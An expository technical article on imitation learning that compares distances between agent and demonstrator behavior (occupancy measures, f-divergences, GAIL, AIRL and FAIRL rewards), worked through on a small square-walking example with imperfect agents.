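# Choosing the distance between agent and demonstrator behavior in imitation rewards

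## What is an imitation reward, and when does the choice of distance matter?

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a task from examples of a demonstrator doing it. The demonstrator may be a person or another program. Engineers use imitation learning when showing a behavior is easier than writing a rule that scores it. For example, few people who can pick up a cup could define a good grasp in numbers.

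Some methods train an agent to raise an imitation reward, which is a score for how closely its behavior resembles a demonstrator's. Computing this score requires a measure of the distance between two behaviors, and designers have many to choose from. The choice matters mainly when the agent can't copy the demonstrator perfectly, and most real agents can't.

### Basic terms, on a small square

Suppose a demonstrator walks clockwise around a square with 1 m sides, moving one corner per time step. The corners, in order, are A, B, C and D, and they represent the stages of a job whose order matters. There are two other places near C. X is a drop 0.1 m from C, and L is a safe lay-by 1 m outside C. The demonstrator visits neither.

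A *state* is the agent's situation at one time step, which in this example is its location at one of the six places. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as walking to B. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). Under the demonstrator's policy, it walks from A to B with probability 1, and so on around the circuit. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of behavior.

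The *occupancy measure* condenses all the trajectories a policy might produce into one table of shares. For each state-action pair it gives the share of time that the policy spends there, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

P is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of each later step, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Some papers leave out the factor 1 − γ, which only rescales the table. A state's share is the sum of the shares of all the actions in that state.

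Discounting gives earlier corners of the square more weight. If the demonstrator always starts at A and γ is 0.9, A gets about 29% of the total and D only 21%, because A always comes first. At γ = 0.99, the two shares are 25.4% and 24.6%. To keep the numbers simple, we assume the demonstrator starts at a random corner, so each corner gets exactly a quarter.

Two facts make this table the usual object to compare. The first concerns rewards: if a reward depends only on the current state and action, the total that a policy expects to earn depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same table earn the same under every such reward, including whatever unknown reward the demonstrator had in mind. The second is a theorem that Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build on: each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy.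 Dividing a pair's share by the share of its state recovers π(a|s). On the square, all the time at C goes to "walk to D", so the policy at C must be to walk to D. (At X the division is nought by nought. The demonstrator's table tells nobody what to do after a fall.)

### Copying actions, and rewarding resemblance

Behavior cloning, the simplest way to imitate, uses no reward. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the demonstrator's states as inputs and actions as labels. It trains a policy π to give the demonstrated actions high probability, minimizing the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. The agent never has to act in the world while it trains.

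According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the weakness of behavior cloning is that its training data cover the demonstrated states but not the unseen states that the policy's own errors lead to. A slightly misaligned grasp produces a view of the object that no demonstration contains, so the next action is a guess. In the classic worst case, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a policy that errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own. This is because it has T chances to err, and one early error can spoil all the remaining steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and runs of 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed the same as on the demonstrator's states.

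Researchers still disagree about how bad this is in practice. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth comes partly from the loss function used in the older analysis. With the logarithmic loss above, a deterministic demonstrator, and one policy shared across all time steps, the bound on the gap grows only linearly with the length of the task. But the paper's main analysis assumes that the agent's policy class (the set of policies it can represent) contains the demonstrator's policy, and that assumption tends to fail.

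Imitation can fail more severely when actions are continuous, as with the joint commands of a robot. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps small disturbances by itself. Sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent this growth, and policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid it in these problems. The lower bound on error holds for every method that learns from the recorded demonstrations alone, so a better objective cannot remove the exponential growth if the agent never acts in the environment during training.

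Evidence also suggests that error in copying actions is a poor guide to the resulting behavior. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built a simulated robot-arm benchmark with scripted demonstrators that move the way people do, and trained cloned policies on it. On two tasks, the loss on held-out demonstrations kept growing while task success held steady or rose. A policy stopped at the lowest held-out loss did substantially worse than the final one. A more direct measure, the squared distance between demonstrated and generated actions, tracked success better but went flat after 200,000 training steps while success kept climbing. One of their conjectures, which they haven't tested quantitatively, is that an overfitted policy follows the nearest demonstrated motion more closely and so stays in familiar states. If it is right, imitation is better measured by the states the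 agent reaches than by its error in copying actions.

An imitation reward does measure that. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the common form as a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Estimate, for each state-action pair, how the agent's occupancy compares with the demonstrator's.
3. Turn the comparison into a reward for each pair, update the policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of reward), and start again.

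No demonstration goes into the lay-by L, so the cloning loss contains no term for it, and what the policy does there doesn't affect the loss. If the agent strays into L during training with the loop above, the loop records the visit and can penalize it because the demonstrator never goes there. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) generalize this contrast in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. Cloning matches the demonstrator's actions given the states, while the reward-based methods also push the agent to match the states the demonstrator visits. Based on experiments with simulated bodies, they attribute most of the reward-based methods' advantage with few demonstrations to this matching of states.

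An agent trained with an imitation reward has to practice in the environment, which takes computing time and, on real machines, carries some risk. This is one reason people still use cloning, which Park and Levine describe as the main basis of today's large-scale robot control.

### Sound distances share one zero

A distance is sound if it reaches its minimum when, and only when, the two behaviors are the same. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, treats this as the natural minimum requirement and shows that scheduled sampling, a successful method, violates it. Scheduled sampling trains a text generator to predict the next word of a real sentence, but partly from prefixes the generator has produced itself. When this is pushed to its limit, the objective is lowest for a generator that learns which words are common at each position and ignores the preceding words. More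 data or computing cannot fix this, because the objective itself has the wrong minimum.

The standard distances between occupancy measures pass the test. *SequenceMatch* (2023) expresses a family of them in one form, including the f-divergences (which compare probabilities point by point) and the Wasserstein distance (which measures how far probability has to move). All are zero when the occupancy measures agree, and if the state-action occupancies agree, so do the policies. However, a distance of zero guarantees a match only in the quantity being compared. If that quantity is the share of time spent in each state, the agent may score perfectly while taking different actions from the demonstrator.

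An agent that could drive any of these distances to zero would learn the same policy whichever one the designer picked. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) makes the same point about models of images. All consistent training objectives give the same result when the model is correct and data are unlimited, but they can give very different results when the model can't match the data. The paper's toy example uses three distances to fit the same model, a single round blob, to the same data, which form several clumps. One distance spreads the blob over all the clumps and the empty space between them, while the other two place it on only one clump.

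### Why the match is never exact

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between agent and demonstrator into three kinds of error, which come from a policy class that lacks the demonstrator's policy, too few demonstrations, and imperfect search. A difference in bodies or senses belongs with the first kind, but it deserves separate treatment because a larger network won't fix it.

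**The policy class is too small.** *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that demonstrators often work from richer representations than the learner's policies can express. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner's policy can only express one preferred steering angle with a fixed spread around it, so cloning averages left and right and steers straight into the obstacle. Since no policy in this class reproduces the driver, Ke and colleagues focus on choosing an objective under which the agent fails safely.

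**There are few demonstrations.** The agent's behavior is compared with a handful of recorded runs, since the demonstrator's true occupancy measure is unknown. In a large environment, almost every state-action pair is missing from the recordings, and Ho and Ermon point out that an exact match would forbid the agent to visit any of the missing pairs, merely for lack of data. An exact match is therefore undesirable here. The agent has to generalize, and the distance influences which departures from the recordings are penalized only lightly.

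**The agent's body or senses may differ from the demonstrator's.** Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that a human driver at a junction can read hand gestures a self-driving car may not recognize. Humanoid robots can't reproduce human motion exactly because their proportions differ. Even a robot of the same make and model as the demonstrator's will gradually diverge from it as its parts wear. *Learning from Observation*, a survey by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), also lists differences in battery charge, surface friction and load, and the case of a slow robot with a fast demonstrator. Sometimes the agent could perform the second half of a movement but can't reach it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues imagine a humanoid that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but never gets that far.

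Training a neural network means searching a rough loss landscape, and the search can settle on a poor solution. Reinforcement learning is harder still, because in the worst case the agent must explore every path through the environment to find the one that earns reward. The designer therefore deploys whatever agent training had produced when it ended, which may not be the best one possible.

More data shrinks the second of these errors, and more computing may shrink the last. Neither helps an agent that can't express or physically perform the demonstrator's behavior. Such an agent must depart from the demonstrator somewhere, and the choice of distance determines which departures the reward penalizes least.

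### Four imperfect agents

A *near-match* is behavior that a given distance scores as close to the demonstrator's but that isn't identical to it. A near-match that fails the task, for instance by stalling or doing the steps in the wrong order, is a *degenerate match*. *Exploitation* is when an agent earns a high imitation reward through behavior that the designer would reject. All three terms depend on somebody's judgment of what the task was. It helps to fix that judgment for the square before applying any distance, especially because the distances rank the following four agents differently.

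| Walker | A | B | C | D | X (drop) | L (lay-by) | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | clockwise |
| Drop agent | 25% | 25% | 24% | 25% | 1% | 0 | clockwise |
| Lay-by agent | 25% | 25% | 24% | 25% | 0 | 1% | clockwise |
| Anticlockwise agent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | anticlockwise |
| Shuttling agent | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A to B and back |

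The drop agent might be a robot with a worn joint. One step in a hundred, or once every 25 laps, it falls into X when it should be at C, and someone lifts it back onto the route. The rescue keeps the example simple because a fall never leads to further errors. A designer would still reject this agent, because each fall may break something and in real use there may be nobody to rescue it.

The lay-by agent departs from the route exactly as often, but most designers would keep it because it loses 1% of its time and does no harm. L is a much better place to be than X, even though it is ten times as far from C.

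An agent that can only steer left would go round anticlockwise. It would spend the right share of time at each corner but never make any of the demonstrator's moves. Burnwal and colleagues use nearly the same case, two walkers going opposite ways round a circle, to show that matching the states visited doesn't guarantee matching behavior. The designer would reject this agent because the corners here are stages of a job. The same agent might do well on a night watchman's round, where each corner only needs a regular visit.

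The shuttling agent could come from a search that stopped early. Half of its moves, those from A to B, match the demonstrator's, and it visits only places the demonstrator visits. But it repeats the first two stages forever and never reaches C or D, so it never finishes the job, and the designer would reject it too.

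## Should the reward compare states, actions, transitions or whole trajectories?

A designer has to choose what to compare before choosing a distance. The options differ in how much the demonstrator has to supply and in which differences between two behaviors they ignore. A *transition* is a pair of consecutive states, (s, s′), such as A followed by B.

| Compared | Needed from the demonstrator | Differences that can remain at distance zero |
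|---|---|---|
| States | States, in any order | Direction, order of steps, actions |
| Transitions | Consecutive states, for example from video | Which action caused each move; habits that rely on memory |
| State-action pairs | States, with the action taken in each | Habits that rely on memory |
| Trajectories | Many complete runs | None |

### States alone miss the direction of travel

Total variation is a convenient distance for trying these out on the square. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two tables of shares, so it is 0 when the tables are identical and 1 when they have no overlap.

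The anticlockwise agent and the demonstrator have identical state distributions, so the total variation and every other distance between those distributions is 0. A reward computed from states alone therefore gives this agent the maximum reward. The demonstrator's transitions are A→B, B→C, C→D and D→A, while the agent's are A→D, D→C, C→B and B→A, each occurring 25% of the time. Because they share no transitions, the total variation between the transition distributions is ½ × 8 × 0.25 = 1, the largest possible value.

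The shuttling agent's total variation from the demonstrator is 0.5 on states and 0.75 on transitions. It therefore ranks well below the anticlockwise agent if the designer compares states, but above it if the designer compares transitions.

Ghasemipour and colleagues still found a use for matching states. A target distribution over states doesn't have to come from a demonstrator, so they designed some by hand, using a short script, and trained simulated robots to match them. One robot arm learned to trace a sine curve on an imaginary cylinder. The same kind of arm also learned to push an object, but far less well than it does with ordinary reinforcement learning on the task's own reward.

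### Trajectories give the largest distance

Comparing whole trajectories can only bring out more differences, never fewer. Ke and colleagues prove this for every f-divergence. An f-divergence between two distributions P and Q has the form

D(P, Q) = Σₓ Q(x) · f(P(x) / Q(x))

where f is a convex (upward-curving) function with f(1) = 0. Total variation uses f(u) = ½|u − 1|. The theorem says that the divergence between two policies' trajectory distributions is at least as large as the divergence between their state-action distributions, averaged over the T steps of a run.

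To prove this, let P(τ) and Q(τ) be the probabilities that the demonstrator and the agent produce trajectory τ. Let K(z|τ) be the probability that a randomly chosen step of τ has the state-action pair z. K depends only on the trajectory, so it is the same for both policies. Averaging it over a policy's trajectories gives that policy's state-action distribution, P(z) or Q(z).

1. The shares K(z|τ) add up to one over all z, so we can split the trajectory divergence into Σ_z Σ_τ Q(τ)K(z|τ) · f(P(τ)K(z|τ) / Q(τ)K(z|τ)). The factor K cancels inside f, so nothing has changed.
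2. For a fixed z, the inner sum is Q(z) times a weighted average of f. Because f is convex, the average of f is at least f of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average ratio is P(z)/Q(z).
3. Each inner sum is therefore at least Q(z) · f(P(z)/Q(z)). Adding these up over z gives the state-action divergence.

The same argument applies to the discounted occupancy measure if step t is picked at random with probability proportional to γᵗ. It also applies to states and anything else the trajectory determines.

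On the square, each action determines the next state, so the shuttling agent's distance is 0.75 on both state-action pairs and transitions. On runs of three or more states, the distance rises to 1 because the shuttling agent always returns to its starting state after two moves and the demonstrator never does, so they share no runs.

The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over draws from P. With this divergence, the coarser comparison loses exactly the average divergence between the distributions of trajectories that pass through the same pair. Ke and colleagues state this formula for all f-divergences, but their derivation uses a property of the logarithm, and the formula fails for total variation.

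### Why few rewards compare trajectories directly

Ke and colleagues argue that designers really want to match the trajectory distribution, but they minimize the state-action divergence instead because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with length. With six places and six destinations, a state-action table for the square has 36 entries, while there are 6¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, possible sequences of 100 places. When states are continuous, two runs are almost never identical, so the recorded runs and the agent's runs don't overlap. The total variation between them is then 1 for both good and bad agents, which gives the agent nothing to learn from.

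No practical number of demonstrations solves this. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies the distribution of a run's total reward when the demonstrator may rely on memory. It constructs problems with S states and H steps in which any algorithm given (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations still has an expected total variation of at least 0.18, even if it knows the environment and the reward perfectly. For six states and ten steps, that is almost two million demonstrations. A trajectory determines its total reward, so by the inequality above, the total variation between trajectory distributions is at least as large.

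Whole trajectories can still be compared in other ways. Alignment scores compare single trajectories, and some other distances couple two processes through time. The KL divergence between trajectory distributions splits into single steps. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities. Agent and demonstrator share the environment, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. For trajectories of T steps, the forward KL, KL(demonstrator‖agent), is therefore T times the average KL divergence between the two action distributions over the demonstrator's states.

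Behavior cloning minimizes that average, so in this sense it already compares whole trajectories. The factor T is one way to explain why it does worse on long tasks.

The reverse KL, KL(agent‖demonstrator), splits in the same way, except that the average is over the agent's states. This requires a demonstrator who can say during training what they would do in every state the agent reaches. DAgger, a method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, collects these answers. Ke and colleagues show that the total variation between trajectories is at most T times the average difference between the two action distributions on the agent's states.

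This bound can be useless, however. Their example is a racing agent that leaves the track immediately and then does exactly what the demonstrator would do off the track. Its average error over T steps is only 1/T, because it makes one wrong choice and then acts correctly in places it should never have been. Multiplying by T gives a bound of 1, which total variation can never exceed.

### When state-action pairs are enough

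Comparing state-action pairs avoids that mistake because the table records both where the agent goes and what it does there. In the exact case, this comparison also loses no information if both policies are *Markov*, meaning that the probability of each action depends only on the current state.

The reason is the one-to-one link between policies and occupancy measures from the previous section. A table of shares is a valid occupancy measure if it has no negative entries and meets one condition for each state, which Ho and Ermon give (here with shares that add up to one):

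Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s|u, b) · ρ(u, b)

The last sum runs over all previous states u and actions b. P(s|u, b) is the probability that taking action b in state u leads to s, and p₀(s) is the probability of starting at s. The time spent in a state must equal the time due to starting there plus the time due to arriving there. For example, a walker on the square can't spend half its time at A and half at C, because no side joins them.

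Dividing each state-action pair's share in a valid table by its state's share gives a policy. With that policy fixed, the conditions become one linear equation per state, and they have a single solution because γ is below 1. The table must therefore be this policy's occupancy measure. No other policy has this table, because any policy's table is its state shares multiplied by its action probabilities, and the same division recovers the policy (except in states it never visits, where its action probabilities make no difference). *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) proves the same link for fixed-length tasks, with a separate table and policy for each time step.

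So if the tables agree exactly, the policies agree, and they produce the same distribution of trajectories from the same start in the same environment.

Near-matches have no such guarantee. The total variation between the drop agent's state-action table and the demonstrator's is only 0.01. But if the agent has an independent 4% chance of falling on each lap, about 64% of its 100-step runs contain at least one fall. The demonstrator never falls, so the total variation between their trajectory distributions is about 0.64, and over 1,000 steps it is almost 1. The figures are the same for the lay-by agent, so comparing trajectories gives rare departures more weight but doesn't distinguish harmless ones from harmful ones.

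### Demonstrators who remember

The one-to-one link also fails when the demonstrator isn't Markov. People often aren't, since their next action can depend on what they have just done. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that under mild conditions every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some Markov policy. The two policies can still produce very different trajectories.

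Their example has a single state and two actions, one that repeats and one that stops. For instance, a worker might give a pump exactly three strokes and then stop, with no stroke count in the recorded state. Of the four actions in each run, three are "pump" and one is "stop". Without discounting, the Markov policy with the same occupancy stops with probability ¼ at every step. It gives exactly three strokes in only 11% of runs, none in 25%, and more than three in 32%. The two state-action tables are still identical, so every sound distance between them is zero.

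Pooled demonstrations cause the same problem. Laroche and colleagues point out that a dataset from several policies is equivalent to data from one policy that picks a style at the start of each run and keeps to it, and that a single Markov policy can reproduce the pooled occupancy. Suppose one person always walks around a square clockwise and another always walks anticlockwise. The Markov policy that matches their pooled occupancy chooses either direction with equal probability at every corner, so it often reverses and completes a circuit in four moves only one time in eight.

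Adding a clock to the state would fix the pump example, but it isn't always enough. Lazzati and Metelli prove that with only three steps, a demonstrator with a memory can have a distribution of total reward that is at least 0.5 in Wasserstein distance from that of any Markov policy, even one that can act differently at each step. For example, suppose the first leg of a bus trip takes 10 or 11 minutes by chance, and the driver adjusts their speed on the second so that the trip always takes 21. A policy that doesn't know how long the first leg took will be a minute early or late half the time, whatever it does on the second.

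The remedy is to add the missing memory to the state, such as the stroke count, the direction of travel or the minutes elapsed. Lazzati and Metelli let the policy depend on the reward collected so far, and prove that if the reward is known, this is always enough to reproduce the demonstrator's distribution of total reward. This requires a larger table, which grows exponentially in the worst case, so they round the rewards to keep it manageable.

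### Demonstrations without actions

Demonstrations often don't include actions. A video, for example, shows where a person's hand went but not the forces in the muscles. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) therefore compares state transitions instead of state-action pairs, and notes that different policies can produce the same distribution of transitions.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, work out exactly what the replacement costs under the reverse KL. A policy's *inverse dynamics* is the probability that it used action a, given that it moved from s to s′. If agent and demonstrator share the same environment and body, then

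KL on state-action pairs = KL on transitions + KL on inverse dynamics

The proof uses two ways to factor the probability of a triple (s, a, s′). The first is the probability of the pair (s, a) times the environment's probability of s′ given that pair. The environment's probability is the same for both policies and cancels, so the KL on triples equals the KL on pairs. The second is the probability of the transition (s, s′) times the probability of the action given that transition. The KL on triples is therefore also the KL on transitions plus the expected KL between the two policies' action distributions given the transition.

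The last term, the *inverse dynamics disagreement*, is never negative. Matching state-action pairs therefore matches transitions too, but the reverse holds only if the disagreement is zero. It is zero whenever only one action can cause each transition, as on the square. If walking and jumping both led from A to B, an agent that always jumped would perfectly match the transitions of a demonstrator that walked.

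Yang and colleagues tested this in a grid world by giving the agent more and more ways to make the same move. With one way, matching transitions and matching state-action pairs earned equal rewards, and the gap widened as they added more. They also trained simulated bodies, and scored the results with each task's own reward, which the agents never saw:

| Task | States | Transitions | Transitions plus variety bonus | State-action pairs | Demonstrator |
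|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 198 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Double pendulum | 1,089 | 4,241 | 9,360 | 9,175 | 9,319 |
| Hopper | 1,023 | 1,021 | 3,301 | 3,250 | 3,646 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,897 | 3,955 | 5,699 | 6,279 | 5,989 |
| Ant | −5,062 | −1,415 | 2,800 | 5,509 | 5,747 |

Computing the disagreement requires the demonstrator's actions, so Yang and colleagues instead bound it by a term that shrinks as the agent's state-action pairs become more varied, and they add a reward bonus for variety. The bonus closed the gap to state-action matching on the double pendulum and Hopper, and a little over half of the gap on Ant.

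In *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue that the gap matters little for robots. They prove that the disagreement approaches zero in deterministic robot environments, extend the result to environments with bounded randomness, and report comparable performance with and without the demonstrator's actions on several robot tasks. Yang and colleagues' simulated bodies are also deterministic. If the proof covers them, most of the shortfall in the table must come from the difficulty of training on transitions, and the bonus may have helped mainly by making the agent explore. The grid world is cleaner evidence for the disagreement because the experimenters varied the number of actions directly.

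All of this assumes that the agent can make the demonstrator's transitions. The survey by Burnwal and colleagues treats that as the deciding question. When the two bodies move differently, many methods match states instead, which the survey reports has worked in practice even though it can't detect direction. The survey also describes a state-only loss that measures how far each of the agent's states is from the nearest demonstrated one. An agent can minimize this by staying near a few demonstrated states, and the shuttling agent would get a perfect score. The designers of that loss added a second term, the distance from each demonstrated state to the agent's nearest one, which would penalize the shuttling agent for missing C and D.

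An agent that walks the square clockwise at half speed spends every other step halfway along a side. Most designers would accept this agent, but comparing transitions or states doesn't rank it above the anticlockwise agent. It shares no transitions with the demonstrator, so its total variation on transitions is 1, the same as the anticlockwise agent's. Its total variation on states is 0.5, while the anticlockwise agent's is 0. Some methods in the survey first work out which demonstrated transitions the agent can reproduce and then match only those, but the slow agent can't reproduce any of them in one step.

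## Which near-matches do f-divergences forgive?

An f-divergence scores the agent separately at each state or state-action pair, whichever the designer has chosen to compare, using only the ratio of the demonstrator's share to the agent's. f-divergences differ in how heavily they penalize ratios that are too high or too low, and they differ most when one of the two shares is zero.

### Four members of the family

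Let P(x) be the demonstrator's share of entry x and Q(x) the agent's. The general form from the previous section is Σₓ Q(x) · f(P(x)/Q(x)). If f(u) = u log u, where log is the natural logarithm, each term is Q · (P/Q) · log(P/Q) = P · log(P/Q), and the sum is the forward KL. If f(u) = −log u, each term is −Q · log(P/Q) = Q · log(Q/P), and the sum is the reverse KL.

| Divergence | f(u) | Written out | Largest value |
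|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | Σ P log(P/Q) | Infinite, if the agent never does something the demonstrator does |
| Reverse KL | −log u | Σ Q log(Q/P) | Infinite, if the agent does something the demonstrator never does |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) | log 2, about 0.693, if the two have nothing in common |
| Total variation | Half the absolute value of u − 1 | Half the sum of absolute differences | 1, if the two have nothing in common |

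M is the average of the two tables of shares, ½(P + Q). It is positive wherever P or Q is, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) also uses this standard definition. Ke and colleagues list a function without the overall factor of one half, so its values are twice as large.

If every ratio is close to 1, the choice among the smooth members hardly matters. A Taylor expansion of f around 1 gives

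D(P, Q) ≈ ½ f″(1) · Σ (P − Q)² / Q

and only the constant in front depends on f. It is the same for forward and reverse KL, and a quarter as large for Jensen-Shannon. (Total variation is an exception because its f has a kink at 1.) Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, draw the consequence for training: a learner that starts close to its model and is able to match it follows the same path under either KL.

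The drop agent isn't in that position, even though it leaves the route in only one step out of a hundred. The demonstrator's share at X is zero, so the ratio there is 0.

### Scores on the square

The table scores the four imperfect agents by the time they spend in each state.

| Agent | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop agent | 0.01 | 0.0102 | ∞ | 0.0035 |
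| Lay-by agent | 0.01 | 0.0102 | ∞ | 0.0035 |
| Anticlockwise agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttling agent | 0.5 | ∞ | 0.693 | 0.216 |

The drop agent differs from the demonstrator only at C, where it spends 24% of its time instead of 25%, and at X, where it spends 1% instead of 0%. Forward KL weights each place by the demonstrator's share, so the time at X adds nothing to the score and only 0.25 · log(0.25/0.24) = 0.0102 remains. Reverse KL weights each place by the agent's share, so it includes the term 0.01 · log(0.01/0), which is infinite. Jensen-Shannon compares each distribution with their average, M, which has 24.5% at C and 0.5% at X. The KL divergence from M is 0.0051 for the demonstrator and 0.0020 for the agent, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is half their sum, 0.0035.

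The shuttling agent never visits C or D, so its forward KL is infinite. It spends twice the demonstrator's share of time at each of A and B, so log(Q/P) is log 2 at both, and its reverse KL is therefore log 2.

No choice of f can separate the lay-by agent from the drop agent, because swapping the names X and L turns one into the other and only reorders the terms of the sum. To keep one and reject the other, a designer needs a distance that uses some information about the places.

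Reverse KL produces a poor ranking here, despite its reputation as the cautious choice. It gives an infinite penalty to the lay-by agent, the only one of the four that most designers would keep, and a modest penalty to the shuttling agent, which never finishes the job.

Comparing state-action pairs fixes part of this. The demonstrator never walks from B back to A, so the shuttling agent's reverse KL becomes infinite, and its Jensen-Shannon divergence rises to 0.454. The anticlockwise agent gets the largest possible value on all four measures. The drop and lay-by agents' scores don't change.

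Reverse KL on pairs can still penalize an agent only lightly for stalling. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a coin at each step at A and stays there on heads, so that "stay at A" takes up a fifth of its time. An agent that never leaves A has a reverse KL of log 5, or about 1.6, because the demonstrator sometimes stays at A too.

### Measuring a divergence with a classifier

In practice a designer can't compute these sums, because the demonstrator's P is unknown and the agent's Q is available only through its runs. A lower bound avoids this problem by replacing the unknown probabilities with averages over samples.

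A convex curve is the upper edge of all the straight lines that lie below it. In symbols, f(u) is the largest value of t·u − f\*(t) over all slopes t, where −f\*(t) is the height at which the highest such line of slope t crosses the vertical axis. The function f\* is the *convex conjugate* of f. The bound then takes three steps:

1. Pick any number T(x) for each entry x. Since every line lies below the curve, f(P/Q) ≥ T · P/Q − f\*(T).
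2. Multiply by Q(x) and add up over x. This gives D(P, Q) ≥ Σ P·T − Σ Q·f\*(T).
3. Read each sum as an average. The first is the average of T over the demonstrator's behavior, and the second is the average of f\*(T) over the agent's. Recordings of both are enough to estimate them.

Training T to maximize the right-hand side raises that side towards the divergence. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, give the best choice as T(x) = f′(P(x)/Q(x)), which makes the two sides equal under mild conditions. If the neural network used for T can't represent this function, the estimate is too low.

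For Jensen-Shannon, training T amounts to training an ordinary classifier. Let D(x) be the classifier's probability that x came from the demonstrator rather than the agent. Then

Jensen-Shannon = log 2 + ½ · max over D of [average of log D on the demonstrator + average of log(1 − D) on the agent]

and the bracket is the usual training objective of a two-class classifier. The best classifier outputs P/(P + Q). For the shuttling agent that is ⅓ at A and B, and 1 at C and D. The two averages are −0.549 and −0.405, and the formula returns 0.216, as in the table.

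The same classifier works for the other divergences. When it is optimal, its *logit*, log(D/(1 − D)), equals the log density ratio h = log(P/Q). Arenz and Neumann (2020) derive this in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* and show that unequal numbers of samples from the two sides only add a constant. The designer can then compute any f-divergence by plugging h into a formula.

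### What each method pays the agent

Ke and colleagues and Ghasemipour and colleagues used this framework in the same year to sort existing methods by the divergence they minimize.

| Method | Divergence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Forward KL between actions, on the demonstrator's states | None |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon on state-action pairs, with a bonus for varied actions | log D = −log(1 + e⁻ʰ) |
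| AIRL | Reverse KL on state-action pairs | h |
| FAIRL | Forward KL on state-action pairs | −h · eʰ |

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is Ho and Ermon's method, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is Fu, Luo and Levine's. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, a variant of AIRL, to test the forward KL with everything else held the same.

The rewards have very different shapes. The value h is negative when the agent does something more often than the demonstrator, and positive when the agent does it less often.

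| h | P/Q | AIRL | GAIL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | −10 | −10.0 | 0.0005 |
| −3 | 0.05 | −3 | −3.05 | 0.15 |
| −1 | 0.37 | −1 | −1.31 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | −0.31 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | −0.05 | −60 |

AIRL rewards the agent for what it does too rarely and penalizes it for what it does too often. GAIL's reward is nearly the same as AIRL's on the negative side but flattens out on the positive side, so it mainly discourages excess. In this form, GAIL penalizes a fall into X about as heavily as AIRL does, even though the drop agent's Jensen-Shannon divergence is tiny. Knowing which divergence a method uses is therefore not enough to predict the rewards an agent receives in training.

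FAIRL's reward is unusual in that it is highest where the agent does something somewhat more often than the demonstrator. It is close to zero where the agent does something the demonstrator never does, and steeply negative where the agent does something too rarely. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as covering the demonstrator's behavior from the outside inwards.

The square suggests that the FAIRL reward can push the agent away from the demonstrator's behavior. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose −h·eʰ because its average over the agent's behavior is exactly minus the forward KL. But a reinforcement-learning update holds the reward fixed while it changes the behavior. For the drop agent, the reward is −0.04 at C and 0 at X, so a small update would make the agent fall more often, and the forward KL would rise. The lower bound gives a different reward. With T held fixed, the agent lowers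 the bound by raising the average of f\*(T), which for forward KL is eʰ, the ratio P/Q. This reward is 1.04 at C and 0 at X, so an update would correctly favor C. Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected it because its average is always 1 and so, they concluded, it gives no training signal, but an update follows the differences in reward between places even when the average is constant.

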